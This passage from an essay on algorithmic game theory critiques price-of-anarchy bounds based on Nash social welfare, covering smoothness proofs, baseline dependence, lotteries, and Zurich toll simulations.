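With a baseline of zero and equal weights, the four-outcome game satisfies the inequality with $\Lambda=3$ and $\theta=1$. $\Lambda$ cannot be smaller because a player who alone switched from bottom-right to their strategy in top-left would get only 1, while the geometric mean at top-left is 3. The bound is therefore 3, twice the true ratio of 3/2.

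### The bound of $2^p$

The paper applies its method to games in which each player picks one resource and gains less as it fills up. Player $i$ has weight $w_i$, and each player on resource $j$ gains $f_j(x)$, where $x$ is the total weight on that resource. Each $f_j$ is a sum of terms $x^{-d}$ with nonnegative coefficients and $d$ between 0 and $p$, so multiplying the weight on a resource by $t \ge 1$ divides the gain by at most $t^p$. Nash welfare weights each player by their share of the total weight $M$.

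Let $x_j$ and $x^*_j$ be the weights on resource $j$ in $s$ and $s^*$. A player who switches alone to $j$ shares it with a total weight of at most $x_j + x^*_j$. Compared with $s^*$, this divides their gain by at most $(1+x_j/x^*_j)^p$. Combining the players, the left-hand side of the smoothness inequality is at least $W(s^*)$ divided by the $p$-th power of

$$\prod_j \Bigl(1+\frac{x_j}{x^*_j}\Bigr)^{x^*_j/M} \le \sum_j \frac{x^*_j}{M}\Bigl(1+\frac{x_j}{x^*_j}\Bigr) \le 2,$$

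where $j$ runs over the resources in use in $s^*$. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and the weights in $s$ add up to $M$. The game is therefore smooth with $\Lambda = 2^p$ and $\theta=1$, so the bound of $2^p$ holds for pure and coarse correlated equilibria.

Maximizing the product of utilities instead of their sum changes the optimum as well as the ratio, as in the earlier example where all players crowd onto one valuable resource. With 100 players, that resource is worth 100, split equally among its users, and everyone except player 1 also has a private resource worth 1. The maximum sum is 199, compared with 100 when everyone crowds onto the large resource, so the ratio is 1.99. The product is highest when 37 players share the large resource and get about 2.7 each, which gives a sum of 163. The ratio of geometric means is about 1.44, within the bound of 2 for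 $p=1$.

In *Nash Social Welfare in Selfish and Online Load Balancing*, Bilò, Monaco and colleagues (2020) had already found a bound of $2^p$ for pure equilibria in games where each player picks one resource, whose cost is a polynomial of degree at most $p$ in its load. But their objective is to minimise the geometric mean of the players' costs. The bound is exact, and lower than the one for the sum of costs, which is 5/2 for $p=1$ and about 9.6 for $p=2$.

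The comparison reverses in other games. When players can choose sets of several resources, the ratio for the geometric mean with linear costs rises from 2 to $n$, the number of players, while the ratio for the sum stays at 5/2. When each player is negligible, Bilò and his co-authors find a worst case of $e^{p/e}$, which is about 1.44 for $p=1$, compared with 4/3 for the sum. Pigou's roads attain this worst case. With a share $x$ of drivers on the narrow road, the geometric mean of travel times is $x^x$, which is lowest at $x=1/e$, or about 37 per cent of drivers, whereas the sum is lowest when half of them take that road.

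A product of costs does not depend on the players' units, but it does depend on their zero points. Minimising it favours unequal outcomes more than minimising the sum does, whereas maximising a product of gains favours equal ones. For example, costs of 1 and 9 have a lower product than costs of 4 and 4, although their total is higher. Bilò and colleagues describe the geometric mean as a compromise between efficiency and equity whether one maximises or minimises it, but this is wrong for costs.

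### Baselines, positive gains and lotteries

A product of gains depends on the baseline, which is the utility each player would get otherwise. The ratio of 9/4 in the four-outcome game assumes a baseline of 0 for both players. If the row player's baseline is 0.9 instead, the products at top-left and bottom-right are 8.1 and 2.2, and the ratio is about 3.7. If only the column player's baseline is 0.9, bottom-right has the highest product and the ratio is 1. Adding a constant to all of a player's utilities no longer matters, because it also moves the baseline, but a disagreement about what would happen otherwise still matters.

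Gains must also be positive. Two losses of 1 have the same product as two gains of 1, and a single player with no gain makes the product zero. The requirement rules out some natural baselines. In the four-outcome game, the column player's safety level is 2, which is also that player's payoff at the bottom-right equilibrium. The equilibrium therefore has a Nash welfare of zero when safety levels are the baseline. Positive gains are a natural assumption in a resource allocation game where the baseline is getting nothing, as in the paper's application.

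For traffic, Shilov, He and their co-authors measure a traveller's gain as how far the traveller's cost falls below a reservation cost, above which the traveller would stay at home. In the game with costs 1, $w$ and $w+1$, a reservation cost of $R$ gives a ratio of $(R-1)/(R-w)$. For $w=100$ this is 50.5 when $R=102$, 1.99 when $R=200$ and 1.11 when $R=1{,}000$. The reservation cost therefore affects the ratio much as the arbitrary constant $K$ did. It is an improvement on $K$ only if someone can find out the cost above which people would stay at home.

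When outcomes are random, the Nash welfare of expected gains can differ from expected Nash welfare. Suppose two players play matching pennies, and the winner gains 9 and the loser gains 1. In every coarse correlated equilibrium, each player expects to gain 5, so the Nash welfare of expected gains is 5. But every outcome has a Nash welfare of 3, so expected Nash welfare is 3.

*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* uses the Nash welfare of expected gains, because players judge lotteries by their expected gains. The bound for coarse correlated equilibria depends on this choice, and the proof gives no guarantee for expected Nash welfare, which is never higher and may be much lower. The paper also compares equilibria with the best single outcome. In matching pennies this makes the ratio 3/5, although a price of anarchy should be at least 1. Allowing the planner to randomise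 would raise the ratio to 1, but the theorem does not cover that stronger benchmark.

For repeated play, the choice of welfare measure depends on whether players can make up for bad rounds with good ones. If they take turns winning, for example, their average gains are equal. But expected Nash welfare is the better measure if each round affects different people or a loss in one round does lasting harm.

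### When costs share a unit

Many games in the price-of-anarchy literature concern delays or payments, which already have a common unit. A minute is the same length for every driver, and zero minutes has an obvious meaning. Replacing the sum with a product here discards information. If changing one driver's route adds 10 minutes to their trip and saves another driver 20, a planner can tell that the total falls by 10 minutes without knowing how either driver feels about it.

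But the same delay can affect one driver's welfare more than another's. Suppose one driver would pay 60 francs to save an hour and another would pay 10. A change to a junction saves the first driver 10 minutes, worth 10 francs, and delays the second by 30 minutes, worth 5 francs. The change lowers the total cost by 5 francs but raises the total time by 20 minutes. Counting francs gives more weight to people who can pay more, while counting minutes gives an urgent hospital visit the same weight as a leisurely shopping trip. A planner could also use a weighted sum, but would have to justify the weights.

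Shilov, He and colleagues show that the choice of social objective can determine whether a toll raises or lowers the ratio. In a small network with two travellers, a toll of 4 on the congested road raises the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 when the objective is the sum of gains, lowers it from 1.134 to 1.057 when the objective is their product, and leaves it at 1.143 when the objective is the lowest gain.

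They also simulated 14,178 trips on a simplified map of Zurich, with business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers who value time differently. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 francs per kilometre substantially lowered the ratio for the sum, but not for the product or the lowest gain. For the lowest gain, no toll in the tested range did better than no toll at all.

These results are little help in deciding how high real tolls should be. At the higher rate, a 10-kilometre trip would cost less than one centime. Each ratio also compares the equilibrium with the best assignment under the same toll, and counts toll payments as a loss to travellers without counting the revenue as a gain to anyone. A toll can therefore lower the ratio while leaving travellers worse off.
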